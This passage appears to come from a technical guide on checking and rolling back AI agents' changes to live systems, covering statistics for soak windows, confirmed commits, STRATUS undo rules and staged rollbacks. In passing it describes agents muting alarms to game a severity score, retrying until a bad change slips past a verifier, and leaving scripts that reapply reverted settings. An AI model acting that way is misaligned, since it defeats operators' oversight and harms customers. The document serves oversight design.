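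Elapsed time matters in another way for memory leaks, in which a program keeps taking memory without releasing it and crashes when none is left. Watching twenty servers for one hour gives 20 server-hours of data, but if a server takes a day to run out of memory, none will crash in that hour.

A large and varied group can still give an early warning. Lindon and Kallus (2026), in *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry*, describe a real test that checked a new app version for out-of-memory crashes. When a device started the app, it randomly received either the new or the old version, with equal chances. Some devices with a leak crash within minutes and others only after hours, depending on how much memory they have and how people use them. Since half the devices run each version, doubling the number of crashed devices in one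 group gives an estimate of how many would have crashed by then if all had run that version. Lindon and Kallus could see an increase in crashes almost immediately.

The shop's servers are probably too similar for this to work, because with equal memory and evenly spread traffic they may all run well for a day and then crash at about the same time. So the verifier should measure memory use instead of waiting for crashes. A server that starts at 60% memory use and gains one percentage point an hour will take 40 hours to run out, but the upward trend may be clear after three or four hours.

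### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

The calculation for a raised failure rate allows one test, at the end of the window. A verifier that tests every minute gets many more chances to be wrong. Ten independent tests, each with a 5% false alarm rate, produce at least one false alarm 40% of the time:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

If the verifier tests each minute's data separately for an hour, the chance is 95%, so it would reject almost every good change.

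Testing the running total is better, because each test shares most of its data with the one before. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* gives the false alarm rates for medical trials, where researchers are also tempted to check results as they come in. Repeating a 5% test on accumulating data gives a false alarm 14% of the time with five tests, 19% with ten and 37% with 100. With no limit on the number of tests, a false alarm is certain eventually. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) simulated 20,000 trials with 100 looks each and found false alarms in 37.6% of them, compared with only about 2% when using tests designed for repeated looks.

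Extending the soak window because a result is close to the limit also counts as another look at the data. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* allows extra data after an inconclusive result only if the plan provided for it in advance or the test stays valid under repeated looks.

### Sequential testing

Sequential tests are designed for data that arrive over time. The statistician Abraham Wald published the classic version in the 1940s. After each new observation, the test compares how well two hypotheses explain the data so far, and it stops as soon as one explains them sufficiently better than the other.

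In the shop, the hypotheses are a failure rate of 0.1% and a failure rate of 0.2%. Let N be the number of failures so far on the changed servers and B the number expected at the normal rate. The observed count is 2ᴺe^(−B) times as likely under the doubled rate as under the normal one. The logarithm of that ratio is the score:

S = N ln 2 − B

Each failure adds 0.69 to the score, and each stretch of traffic that would normally bring one failure subtracts 1. For error rates of 5% in both directions, the limits are ±ln(0.95/0.05), or ±2.94. At +2.94 the verifier concludes that the rate has doubled. At −2.94 it concludes that the rate is normal, and between the two it keeps counting. On 20 servers, where the normal rate is one failure every ten seconds, the limits work out like this:

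| Time | Expected failures | Rate has doubled | Rate is normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 6 | 13 or more | 4 or fewer |
| 2 minutes | 12 | 22 or more | 13 or fewer |
| 3 minutes | 18 | 31 or more | 21 or fewer |

The verifier can check after every request without raising the false alarm rate. On average it needs a little over a minute if the rate has doubled and about a minute and a half if the rate is normal, compared with 2.6 minutes for the single test. No other test with the same error rates needs less data on average to choose between these two hypotheses.

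The advantage is greatest for serious faults. If the failure rate jumps to 1%, the score reaches the limit after about five seconds and five failures. A verifier that waited for the end of the 2.6-minute window would let about 140 extra requests fail.

Wald's test can take a long time when the true failure rate lies between the two hypothesized rates. At about 0.144%, the score has no tendency to rise or fall. The operators therefore need a maximum length for the test and a rule for what happens when it is reached. *AgentAssay* (2026) adapts Wald's test to check whether an AI agent has become worse after an update. Stopping early saves money there because each trial run can cost from one cent to a dollar.

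Netflix uses sequential testing on its software releases. In *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022) explain that the company's earlier tests were valid only if run once, but developers ran them repeatedly in the hope of finding problems early. The paper simulates this habit with two identical groups, testing after every new pair of observations up to 5,000 pairs. Two standard tests gave false alarms in 57 and 64 of 100 simulations, and the sequential test gave none.

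Netflix's test compares the whole distribution of a measurement between users of the old version and users of the new one, because an average can stay the same while the slowest cases get slower. It draws a band around each group's distribution curve, wide enough to contain the true curve at all times with high probability. If the bands separate at any point, the test reports a difference between the versions. The test doesn't require specifying the size of the increase to detect, such as a doubling.

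In one release, videos took longer to start after the viewer pressed play, and the test detected the delay after about 65 seconds. In another, a bug stopped playback on several kinds of device, and the test detected it in 11 seconds. The older method would have needed 30 minutes or more in both cases. Both examples are selected successes from a service with a very large audience, and Lindon and colleagues note that detection takes longer for measurements with little data.

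Accepting a change takes more data than rejecting a bad one. In the test by Lindon and colleagues, a change passes once the data show, with the required confidence, that the difference is smaller than a tolerance the developer chose. Suppose the shop wants 99% confidence that, for every response time, the share of requests answered within it differs by less than two percentage points between the old and new settings. If the data are checked only once, their formula gives about 120,000 requests in each group, or 20 minutes on 20 servers. A test that allows repeated checks needs more.

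An early pass also wouldn't rule out a slow leak or a failure in the 2 a.m. job. Lindon and Kallus warn that the version that looks better can change depending on how long one waits, and suggest that it may often be right to keep watching for a period fixed in advance. A sequential test is therefore a good basis for rolling back a change early, but not for accepting one early.

### LangChain's check after each deployment

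Suresh (2026), in *How My Agents Self-Heal in Production*, describes a simpler statistical check at LangChain, a company that makes tools for building AI agents. It runs after every deployment of one of the company's own agents:

1. A program collects the error logs from the past seven days and groups them into types. It removes details such as identifiers and times, so that two instances of the same error look alike.
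2. It collects errors from the new version for 60 minutes and groups them in the same way.
3. For each type, it calculates the number of errors expected in an hour and applies a Poisson test, which gives the probability of a count that high if errors arrive independently at the old rate. Below 5%, the program flags the error. It flags an entirely new type if it occurs repeatedly.
4. A second AI agent reads the code changes and the flagged error. It must connect a specific changed line to the error before the case goes any further.
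5. A coding agent then writes a fix for a person to review.

The program runs the test once, at the end of the hour, so it avoids the problem of repeated looks over time. But it still runs a separate test for each type of error. With 40 types, each tested at the full 5% false alarm rate, 87% of deployments would have at least one false alarm. Suresh doesn't correct for this. The second agent is there to filter out errors that the new code didn't cause, including those from traffic spikes or outages at other companies, which also break the assumption of independence.

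By the earlier calculation, an hour is long enough to reliably reveal a doubling only for errors that normally occur about 16 times an hour. For an error that normally occurs six times an hour, the test needs 11 occurrences to raise a flag, so it would miss a doubling about a third of the time. Very rare errors are flagged too easily. If an error occurred only once in the past week, the probability of a single occurrence in the hour after deployment is 0.6%, and one occurrence is enough to raise a flag.

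The weekly average also doesn't account for the time of day, so a deployment at the busiest hour will tend to look worse than it is. Suresh says the system has been most useful for quiet faults, such as code that returns a wrong default value, but gives no counts of faults found or false alarms. The system leaves the faulty version live while the coding agent works on a fix, rather than rolling back. Suresh suggests that severe errors with an unclear cause might call for an immediate rollback.

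### When agents change themselves

Measuring whether an agent has improved after rewriting its own instructions or memory is much harder than counting failed requests, because someone or something has to score the agent's work. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* uses simulations to estimate how much data it takes to decide whether the agent has improved.

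The proposed rule compares the old and new versions on fresh tasks, scored from 0 to 1, and accepts an update only if the improvement exceeds a minimum after allowing for chance. It uses a second set of tasks to measure how much the everyday evaluator, which might be an AI judge, overrates the update compared with a more trusted procedure, and subtracts that bias. It also requires that protected abilities don't get much worse.

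Each simulation ran 3,000 campaigns of ten updates. About half the updates were good, raising the true score by 0.25, and the rest were harmful, lowering it by 0.10. The minimum improvement was 0.05. The rule never accepted a harmful update. With 5,000 observations in each set, it accepted between 52.6% and 76.2% of the good updates, depending on the evaluator's bias, and with 20,000 it accepted all of them.

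Without the correction for bias, more data didn't help. When the evaluator overrated updates by 0.25, a harmful update appeared to gain 0.15, well above the minimum. At least one harmful update passed in 2,997 of the 3,000 campaigns, both with 5,000 observations and with 80,000. A correction measured on the wrong tasks was no better. When the second set showed a bias of 0.05 and the real bias was 0.25, harmful updates passed in every campaign, even with 100,000 observations in each set. A longer soak window reduces errors due to chance, but not errors due to a verifier's bias.

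The paper also calculates how many observations are enough to accept a good update reliably, if its true score is 0.10 above the required level. These are the numbers for a single measure, when three measures share a total error allowance of 5%:

| Update in the sequence | To compare versions | To measure evaluator bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 16,913 | 67,651 | 84,564 |
| 10th | 31,650 | 126,597 | 158,247 |
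| 100th | 46,386 | 185,543 | 231,929 |

The numbers grow because all the updates share a single 5%, so each later update gets a smaller part. At one observation a minute, the first update alone would take almost 59 days. These figures are cautious upper estimates because the formula allows for scores that vary as widely as possible. Methods that use the actual variation could need far fewer observations. All the data are simulated, so the study doesn't show how often real agents propose harmful updates or how biased real evaluators are.

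### What no practical window catches

Some faults are too rare to show up reliably in any practical soak window. If a change will destroy the order database about once a year, the fault has roughly a 1 in 9,000 chance of appearing in a one-hour window, and the window would have to last three years to raise that chance to 95%.

Butler and Finelli consider an extreme case: equipment such as flight controls, whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must be no more than one in a billion. At that rate, the average time to a failure is about 10 billion hours. Testing one copy until it fails would take over a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years. Few changes to an online shop need that level of reliability, but some mistakes an agent could make, such as deleting both data and backups, are serious enough that even a very small chance of them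 matters.

Other faults cause a failure on a particular date instead of at a steady rate. If an agent installs a security certificate that expires in 90 days, every test of whether the service works will pass until then. The formula e^(−λT) doesn't apply, because the chance of failure is zero for 90 days and then close to certain. Checking the expiry date would find this problem in a second, but nobody can write such a check for a fault that depends on next year's software or on a kind of order no customer has placed yet.

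Littlewood and Strigini (2011) argue in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that the limit on what testing can show varies with the system, the available evidence and what engineers know about similar systems. Faster computers have moved that limit by making very large simulated tests practical. But as the number of tests grows, the main source of doubt shifts from chance to whether the test equipment and the program that judges the results can be trusted. Where the evidence still falls short, they see only a few honest choices: deploy with limited confidence, set a less strict requirement at first and treat it openly as a decision about acceptable risk, or don't deploy.

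## Deciding whether to accept or roll back

A soak window must end in a decision to accept the change or roll it back. Operators should write the rules for that decision before the agent starts work, because explaining away a bad reading is tempting once the change is live and customers are waiting.

### What triggers a rollback

Most rollbacks start from one of five triggers. For the 20 servers in the second stage of the rollout, they could look like this:

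1. The change breaks a hard rule. The connection limits add up to more than 12,000, or the agent has muted an alarm. One violation is enough, whatever the other readings are.
2. A measurement crosses a threshold. The 20 servers fail 23 or more requests in 2.6 minutes, the alarm level for a doubled failure rate.
3. The changed servers do worse than the unchanged ones. Their failure rate is clearly above that of the other 180 servers over the same minutes. This comparison also protects a good change when a network fault raises failures everywhere.
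4. Evidence is missing. A server stops reporting its limit, or the failure counts stop arriving.
5. A timer expires. The window has reached its maximum length and nobody has accepted the change.

The triggers need to cover more than the problem the agent set out to fix. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters for agents that write rules for their own future behavior. After a failure, the agent proposes a rule meant to prevent a repeat. A program outside the agent's control then replays up to three failed sessions and up to two successful ones with the rule in force. It keeps the rule only if the relevant score rises by at least 0.05 in one of the failed sessions and no score in any session falls by 0.05 or more.

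In 16 runs with four models, the program rejected 383 rules after replay. Of these, 211 (55%) had improved the failure that prompted them but worsened something that used to work. If the program had checked only the original failure, it would have accepted all 211. Some of these rejections may be mistakes, since agents behave differently from run to run and Tayebati and colleagues did not measure whether a second replay would lead to the same decision.

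A broken hard rule calls for an immediate rollback, but not every trigger does. A short gap in the readings is a reason to stop the rollout where it is, because a rollback is also a change, and nobody can tell whether it is working without readings. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes a similar default for agents' actions, in which an action goes ahead only if every control that applies to it returns a positive result.

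Tallam also lists six responses besides allowing or refusing an action. In the shop, the operators could pause the rollout at 20 servers, escalate the decision to a person, narrow the agent's access to 2 servers, modify the change by lowering the new limit from 80 to 55, defer the next stage until after the evening peak, or roll back to the limit of 50. The list is part of a design, and Tallam has tested only its core decision program, without a live agent.

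### Reverting unless someone confirms

Network engineers particularly need automatic rollback, because a wrong setting on a router can cut the connection they would use to correct it. *NETCONF Protocol* (Enns, 2011), which defines a protocol for configuring network equipment, sets out a standard remedy called the confirmed commit. An engineer prepares the new configuration in a working copy, then commits it to make it live. A confirmed commit also starts a timer, 10 minutes by default, and the device must restore the earlier configuration unless a second, confirming commit arrives in time. Juniper's *Commit the Candidate Configuration Only After Confirmation Using NETCONF* explains that if the change locks the engineer out, access returns after the deadline.

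The name "confirmed commit" is confusing because it refers to a commit that still needs confirmation. An entry in the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2013) explains that this usage comes from Juniper's own software.

Enns recommends a procedure close to the full method in this reference: lock the configuration, save a copy, load and validate the new version, apply it, test it, make it permanent and release the lock. The tests might check whether the device can still reach other machines, or compare its routing table with the earlier one. The main difference is that in Enns's procedure the same application makes, tests and confirms the change.

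By default, the confirming commit must come from the session that made the change, so an AI agent could confirm its own work. If the first commit sets a token, however, the standard allows any session with that token to confirm. For independent verification, a tool outside the agent's reach should issue the first commit and give the token only to the verifier.

The token also lets the change remain in place after the session that made it ends. Without the token, the device restores the old configuration as soon as that session ends, so starting a soak window by ending the agent's session would undo the change before anyone could test it.

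Enns requires a device that restarts before the timer expires to restore the old configuration, but the later correction exempts commits with a token. On a device that follows the original text, a restart test during the window would revert the change. On devices with a separate startup configuration, even a confirmed change can disappear at the next restart unless someone copies it there.

An agent that makes several changes in a row also risks losing good changes along with a bad one. Each new unconfirmed commit resets the timer, but if no confirmation arrives, the device returns to its state before the first such commit. The rollback can also erase changes that other people made in the meantime, so Enns strongly suggests locking a shared configuration first.

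Amazon's release pipelines use the opposite default and keep a change unless an alarm goes off. The two defaults give different results only when the verifier reaches no verdict. Suppose operators make 1,000 changes, 50 of them bad, and the verifier reaches no verdict on 2% of them, for reasons unrelated to whether the change is good. Reverting those 20 changes would undo 19 good ones to remove one bad one. That is worthwhile only if leaving the bad change in place would do more than 19 times as much harm as an unnecessary rollback.

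The case for reverting by default is stronger if bad changes are likely to stop the verifier from reaching a verdict. If 20% of bad changes and 1% of good ones do so, 10 bad changes and about 10 good ones will have no verdict. Reverting by default then removes about one bad change for every good one it undoes. The router is an example, because losing contact with it is evidence of a fault. Reverting by default therefore suits changes to networks, logins, firewalls and monitoring. Keeping changes by default is better where bad changes rarely interrupt the readings and a mistaken rollback would do real harm.

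### How many rollbacks undo good changes

When bad changes are rare, even a good verifier will be wrong in many of its rollbacks. Suppose 50 of 1,000 changes are bad, and a verifier catches 90% of the bad ones and wrongly rejects 5% of the good ones. On average, it will roll back 45 bad changes and 47.5 good ones, so about half of its rollbacks will be of good changes.

In general, if a share b of changes is bad, and the verifier catches a share c of them and wrongly rejects a share f of the good ones, the share of rollbacks that remove a bad change is:

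q = bc / (bc + (1 − b)f)

With the same verifier, the result depends heavily on how many changes are bad:

| Bad changes in 1,000 | Bad changes rolled back | Good changes rolled back | Good changes, share of rollbacks | Bad changes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 49.5 | 85% | 1 |
| 50 | 45 | 47.5 | 51% | 5 |
| 200 | 180 | 40 | 18% | 20 |
| 400 | 360 | 30 | 8% | 40 |

The last row is closest to agents attempting hard repairs. In the Incident-Arena tests by Fu and colleagues, even the best configuration failed in about 36% of trials. For work like that, the 40 bad changes that get through are a much more serious problem than wrong rejections. For routine edits to settings, the first two rows are probably more realistic, and the best improvement is to reduce wrong rejections. With 50 bad changes, cutting the wrong rejection rate from 5% to 1% lowers the number of good changes rolled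 back from 47.5 to 9.5.

A false rollback can still be a reasonable decision. If keeping a bad change costs K and undoing a good one costs U, rolling back after a rejection is worthwhile when:

qK > (1 − q)U

With 50 bad changes in 1,000, this holds if keeping a bad change does at least 1.06 times as much harm as undoing a good one. With 10 bad changes in 1,000, it has to do at least 5.5 times as much harm. Restoring a connection limit on 2 servers does almost no harm, so the operators can roll back on weak evidence. Undoing a repair that has just ended an outage does much more harm.

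They can also pause the rollout after a rejection and run a second check before deciding. If the second check has the same error rates and its errors are unrelated to the first, only about 2 of the 47.5 rejected good changes still get rolled back. But 4.5 of the 45 rejected bad ones now pass, raising the number of bad changes accepted from 5 to 9.5. All 45 also stay live during the second check. That risk is reasonable if the problem is a slight rise in failures on 2 servers, but not if half the shop's customers can't place orders.

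An agent that may retry after each rejection gets more chances to have a bad change accepted by luck. If the verifier misses 10% of bad changes and its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of ten bad attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Operators who allow retries therefore need to limit them or apply a stricter check to later attempts.

### When several changes overlap

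A trigger may show that something is wrong without showing which change caused it. If five changes are in their soak windows at once and each has a 5% chance of being bad, there is a 23% chance that at least one is bad. Rolling back all five is quick, but it usually removes four good changes along with the bad one.

Operators with more time can undo half the changes and see whether the problem goes away, then repeat this with the half that contains the cause. With eight changes and one cause, this takes three rounds. Each round must be long enough to show whether the problem has gone, which may be a few minutes for a doubled failure rate but a full day for a fault in a nightly job. Halving can mislead operators if the fault occurs only when two changes are combined. Undoing either one stops the fault, so they may blame a change that works well on its own.

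Planning how changes overlap makes it easier to find which one caused a problem. Suppose an agent raises the connection limit while a colleague releases new code. The operators could give 10 servers only the new limit, 10 only the new code and 10 both, and leave the rest alone. If failures rise in both groups with the new code, the code is the likely cause. If they rise only on the servers with both, the two changes don't work together. Comparing groups doesn't work for damage to something all the servers share, such as the database.

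Changes can also pass separately but fail together after their windows have ended. The database has 2,000 connections to spare under the old limits. Two agents could each check this figure and raise a different service's total by 1,500, adding 3,000 between them. Tayebati and colleagues address the same risk among agents' rules by retesting all accepted rules together on every recorded session. The set fails if any score falls by 0.05 or more, even if other scores improve. The equivalent for a live system is to keep the state checks for accepted changes and rerun them all at regular intervals.

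### Rolling back or repairing forward

The alternative to a rollback is repairing forward, which means leaving the change in place and making another one to fix the problem. Suppose the database starts refusing connections after the connection limit has been raised from 50 to 80 on 100 of 200 servers. Rolling back to 50 would stop the refusals but bring back the timeouts that customers complained about. Setting all 200 servers to 55 would allow a total of 11,000 connections, which the database can accept. This would reduce the timeouts somewhat but not end them, because each server needs 75 connections at the peak.

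The new setting would also need its own checks and soak window. The old limit of 50 has worked for a long time and its faults are known, while nobody has tried 55. So the usual advice is to roll back, then work on a better fix when customers aren't affected. Repairing forward makes more sense when the old state was itself an outage, when programs have already written data that the old version can't read, or when the fix is small and already tested.

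Agents' record on repairs supports that advice. Fu and colleagues cite the R2Act benchmark, in which agents chose an invalid recovery action for between 39.5% and 62.0% of the incidents they had diagnosed correctly. They also cite DBA-Bench, in which human database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of scenarios, compared with 17.9% for the best automated method.

Rollback is the safer choice only if it works. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* recommends treating rollback as a tested recovery procedure and identifying irreversible actions before a new version goes live.

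*Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) offers a formula for deciding which recovery actions can go ahead without a person. Each type of action gets a reversibility score r from 0 to 1, based on 30 recovery records that people labeled by hand. Rolling back a configuration scores 0.90, limiting traffic 0.45, moving traffic elsewhere 0.30, draining a machine 0.20 and restarting one 0.10. A simulation estimates the blast radius B, meaning how much of the system the action could affect. The confidence that an action can be undone safely is:

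RC = 1 − (B / B_max)(1 − r)

B_max is the largest blast radius among the actions being considered for the same incident. By default, an action goes ahead automatically if its RC is at least 0.6. A configuration rollback always passes this threshold because its RC can't fall below 0.90.

Dividing blast radius by B_max, the largest blast radius among the options, can let a large action go ahead while sending a much smaller one to a person. Suppose blast radius is counted in servers. If the largest option would affect 200 servers, restarting 80 scores 0.64 and goes ahead. If the only option is to restart 2 servers, it scores 0.10 and goes to a person. Measuring every action against a fixed size, such as the whole system, would avoid this.

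### The STRATUS rule and its proof

STRATUS, the group of repair agents by Chen and colleagues, has the most precise published rule for this decision. It keeps a change only if severity (μ), the weighted count of alerts, broken service agreements and unhealthy machines, has not risen. Chen and colleagues prove that, under this rule, the severity other agents can see never exceeds its starting level. They make three assumptions:

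1. Only one agent writes at a time. A lock keeps out every other agent that could change the system.
2. Undo is faithful. It restores the recorded state exactly.
3. Each plan has a limited length, which STRATUS sets at 20 commands.

Let b be the severity when the detection agent first finds the failure. The proof shows by induction that the severity μ(s) ≤ b for every visible state s, meaning every state outside a plan that is still running. The bound holds at the start, and each step preserves it.

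The first visible state has severity b, so the claim holds there. Now suppose the current state has severity at most b. If an agent only reads, the state stays the same. If a plan commits, the rule guarantees that the severity does not rise. If a plan aborts, undo restores the current state. The next visible state therefore also has severity at most b, and by induction so does every later one.

The third assumption limits how long a plan can hold the lock and how complicated the plan can become, but this argument does not depend on it. Chen and colleagues chose a limit of 20 steps after tests in which agents' success rates leveled off at about 15.

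The proof depends on an assumption missing from the list, that the system changes only when an agent changes it. It treats the state after a read as identical to the state before. In a live service, traffic rises, disks fill up and failures spread while the agents are reading logs, so severity can pass b without any agent making a change. The proof therefore shows that the agents' completed plans don't make things worse, which is useful but narrower than a limit on severity itself.

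The severity score can also fall for bad reasons. Muting an alarm lowers it by removing an alert from the count. If all the weights are equal, a plan that clears three alerts but breaks two machines lowers the score by one, so it commits. Hard rules against muting alarms and losing machines would catch both cases.

Before each write, STRATUS records the action, the resource concerned and that resource's earlier state on a stack. To undo a plan, the undo agent works through the stack mechanically, from the newest entry to the oldest, and restores only the resources listed there. If an agent has edited the same service twice, undoing the second edit and then the first restores the original state, whereas the opposite order would leave the service in the state between the two edits.

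STRATUS uses severity to judge whether a plan has done harm, and three further checks to judge whether the failure is over: the original alert has cleared, users' requests succeed, and all components are healthy. In one test, a service was running the wrong program file. Every component looked healthy, but 115 of 117 test requests failed, so the agent kept working. After it installed the right file, all 120 requests in the next round succeeded. In the experiments, STRATUS returned the system to its original state after a failed attempt and tried a different plan, retrying up to nine times.

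### Does undoing help agents succeed?

Chen and colleagues tested the value of undo by removing parts of STRATUS. They used GPT-4o on two sets of simulated cloud failures, with 13 repair problems in AIOpsLab and 18 in ITBench.

| Version | Solved, AIOpsLab | Average time, AIOpsLab | Average cost, AIOpsLab | Solved, ITBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undo and retry | 69.2% | 812 seconds | $0.88 | 50.0% |
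| Retry without undo | 23.1% | 1,222 seconds | $0.93 | 50.0% |
| One attempt | 15.4% | 73 seconds | $0.16 | 11.1% |

On AIOpsLab, retrying alone solved one more problem than a single attempt, and adding undo solved six more. Chen and colleagues explain that failed repairs left the system harder to fix. On ITBench, undo made no difference. In eight of its problems, restarting the affected programs cleared the fault, so an agent could succeed without making harmful changes that needed undoing.

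The AIOpsLab result is encouraging, but it comes from 13 problems and a 2024 model that is far behind current ones. The full system's success rate also fell to between 33.3% and 56.4% under settings that made the model's output more random. The comparison tests the effect of going back to the start after a failed attempt, so it provides no direct evidence for the severity score.

Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) retested STRATUS in *SREGym* with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 90 problems with three runs each. They compared it with Claude Code, a general coding agent, running the same model. In half the tests they added noise, meaning brief, unrelated disturbances that end by themselves, such as a program that crashes and restarts.

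| Problems repaired | STRATUS | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| All 90, without noise | 78.5% | 75.6% |
| All 90, with noise | 61.1% | 76.3% |
| 13 new kinds of failure, without noise | 59.0% | 74.4% |
| 13 new kinds of failure, with noise | 30.8% | 76.9% |

Without noise, STRATUS did better than any other agent Clark and colleagues tested, and they credit undo and retry for its lead. But it led Claude Code by only three percentage points, and the lead disappeared with noise. They also did not test STRATUS with undo removed.

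When STRATUS's first diagnosis was wrong, it made 3.82 attempts on average without noise and 1.61 with it. If noise had made it undo good repairs, the number of attempts should have risen. Clark and colleagues found that agents often mistake the first plausible problem they see for the real one. An agent that tries to repair a passing disturbance will see it end and may conclude that the repair worked, which would fit these numbers. Checking for longer might reveal the mistake, since the real failure would still be there.

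Another study, *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026), suggests that rollback works best if the agent remembers what it tried. In ScienceWorld, a simulation in which agents carry out science experiments, agents using DeepSeek-V3 completed 67.9% of tasks with no recovery method, 69.4% with rollback alone, 70.5% with written lessons from failed attempts alone, and 76.8% with both.

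The lessons must leave out claims about the current state, because the rollback makes those claims false. After a rollback in the shop, the agent should remember that a limit of 80 can exhaust the database at the evening peak, but it should no longer believe that 100 servers have that limit.

The advantage was smaller with a newer model. Across three benchmarks, Qwen3.8-27B averaged 76.5% with the combined method, compared with 73.5% for the best alternative, which kept lessons but did no rollback. An older rollback method did worse than no recovery on two of the three models. It rolled back about three times per task, compared with about once for the combined method. Even in a simulation that can restore its state perfectly, poorly chosen rollbacks can waste more progress than they save. In live systems, customers can also be harmed while an agent experiments.

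### Repairs that fail after the check

Because STRATUS compares severity only once per plan, it can accept a repair that fails later in the day. Suppose at 10 a.m. the shop has one alert for timeouts and one broken service agreement. With every weight set to 1, severity is 2. An agent raises the limit on 100 servers and the timeouts stop. At 10:05 severity is 0, so STRATUS commits the plan. In the evening, the database refuses connections, which causes three alerts and breaks two service agreements. Severity is now 5, but the plan is already committed, so the rule does not undo it.

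When the detection agent finds the new failure, it resets b to the higher level, 5, and any plan that ends at 5 or below can commit. A series of repairs could therefore each satisfy the rule while the service gets worse from one incident to the next.

Some of STRATUS's successes could fail in this way. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the restarts that solved eight ITBench problems may not work on persistent real faults, such as a wrong setting or broken hardware. Fu and colleagues put such cases in a separate failure class, for repairs that work when the agent declares success but not afterward.

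A soak window would replace the single measurement with a series. If the window lasts T, the change stays only if:

μ(s_t) ≤ μ(s_before) at every check from the end of the settling period until T

This catches any fault that raises severity at one of those checks. In the shop, a window that includes the evening peak would end in a rollback. Ordinary changes in traffic also affect severity over several hours, so it is better to compare with unchanged servers where possible.

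The longer rule weakens the original guarantee in one respect. Customers use the changed system during the window, so nobody can treat the severity in that period as hidden, and it may rise above b until the verifier detects the fault and the rollback finishes. The rule limits how long that lasts, provided that the fault appears within the window and the rollback works.

The larger drawback comes from allowing only one agent to write at a time. If a typical plan takes 5 minutes, the lock allows 288 plans a day without a soak window. If the agent's plan keeps the lock through a one-hour window, that falls to 22, and with a 12-hour window to just under two. Every other repair has to wait, including urgent ones. Retries can make the wait longer. STRATUS retried at least five times in more than 30% of the AIOpsLab problems. An obviously bad attempt would end its window early, but one that fails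 after 50 minutes would use most of the hour.

Releasing the lock during the window lets other agents work, but it undermines the first two assumptions. If another agent changes the same servers, that change may have caused any rise in severity, and restoring the recorded state may erase that agent's work. Giving each service its own lock reduces the waiting, as long as the services are independent. Two services that share a database need a common lock on the total number of connections.

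A practical compromise is to hold the lock while the agent works and during the first severity check, then release it and keep the recorded state until the soak window ends. If a later check fails, the undo program restores a setting only if it is still at the version the agent left. If someone has changed it since, a person decides what to do.

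## Carrying out a rollback in stages

A rollback also changes a live system, usually while customers are already having trouble, so it needs as much care as the change it removes. Suppose the third stage of the shop's rollout has failed. It is the evening peak, 100 of the 200 servers have the limit of 80, and the database is refusing connections. The procedure runs like this:

1. Stop the rollout. No more servers receive the new limit, and other changes to the order service and its database wait. During the Azure Front Door outage of October 29, 2025, according to a Microsoft statement quoted by The Stack, engineers immediately blocked all further configuration changes. Microsoft kept the block in place until November 5 while it added safeguards.
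2. Block the agent's writes. The agent lost its access when the soak window began, but it may have regained it for another attempt, or left a script that will set the limit back to 80.
3. Save the evidence. A restart clears a server's memory, and restoring a setting overwrites the one that failed. A tool should first copy the logs, settings and connection counts. If that takes too long, the operators can take one changed server out of service and leave it untouched for later study.
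4. Choose the recorded state to restore. This is the state from before the change, which may not be the newest one on record. In the Azure outage, the newest "last known good" snapshot already contained the fault.
5. Revert in an order that respects dependencies. When changes build on each other, the latest goes first, as in STRATUS's undo stack.
6. Check after each step. If a step makes things worse, the rollback pauses while people find out why.
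7. Soak the restored system. The verifier watches it under ordinary traffic, here through the next evening peak, because other things may have changed since the snapshot.

The recorded state often has to include more than the setting that changed. For agents that modify themselves, *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* lists the earlier configuration, the versions of tools and programming interfaces, feature switches, traffic routing and any steps needed to convert stored memory back. If a rollback restores only an agent's old instructions, its tools may no longer match them.

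A snapshot of everything avoids such gaps, but restoring it can destroy later work. *Give Your AI Agent an Undo Button for AWS State* (Mishra, 2026) describes a demonstration on LocalStack, a program that imitates Amazon's cloud on a developer's machine. A one-line change deployed successfully but erased all the stored records. Claude Code, the agent in charge, detected the loss and loaded a snapshot, which replaced the whole current state and removed anything created since the snapshot was taken. This is convenient on a test machine, but in the shop it would delete every order placed after the snapshot, so a live rollback should restore only what the change touched.

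### Stages by extent and stages by force

A rollback can proceed by extent, reaching more servers with each step, or by force, undoing more of the system with each step. The steps by force, from weakest to strongest, are usually these:

| Action | What it replaces | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Switch a feature off | Nothing; the new code stays but no longer runs | Somebody must have built the switch beforehand |
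| Restore a setting | One value, such as the connection limit | Servers may have to restart |
| Redeploy the old version | The program | The old program may not be able to read newer data |
| Restore a backup | The stored data | Everything written since the backup is lost |

Operators normally start with the weakest action that could remove the fault and move to a stronger one if the checks still fail. They restore a backup last because that does the most damage. If one request in 500 is an order, the shop takes two orders a second, so restoring a six-hour-old backup would lose 43,200 orders.

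Operators can combine the two kinds of stages by applying any of these actions to a few servers at a time. A Google outage on June 12, 2025 illustrates why they may need both. According to Google's incident report, quoted in Willison (2025), the company had added new code to a central service two weeks earlier. The code went out region by region, but the faulty part never ran during that rollout because only a certain kind of policy change could trigger it. The code also had no feature switch. When such a policy change arrived, it spread worldwide and the service crashed repeatedly in every region.

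Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and prepared an emergency switch to turn the faulty part off. According to a copy of Google's report posted by Ventrata, a ticketing company, the switch was ready after about 25 minutes and in place everywhere within 40. Smaller regions began to recover, but in some larger ones the restarting programs all accessed the same database at once and overloaded it. BTW Media's *One policy, every region* reports that the largest region had trouble for up to 2 hours and 40 minutes, while Google slowed the restarts and moved load to other databases. A switch built in advance would have shortened the first part of the outage, and restarting the programs in batches might have shortened the recovery in the larger regions.

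Microsoft deliberately chose a slower recovery in the Azure outage. It had to reload the configuration on many machines, and it returned traffic to them gradually to avoid overloading them as they came back.

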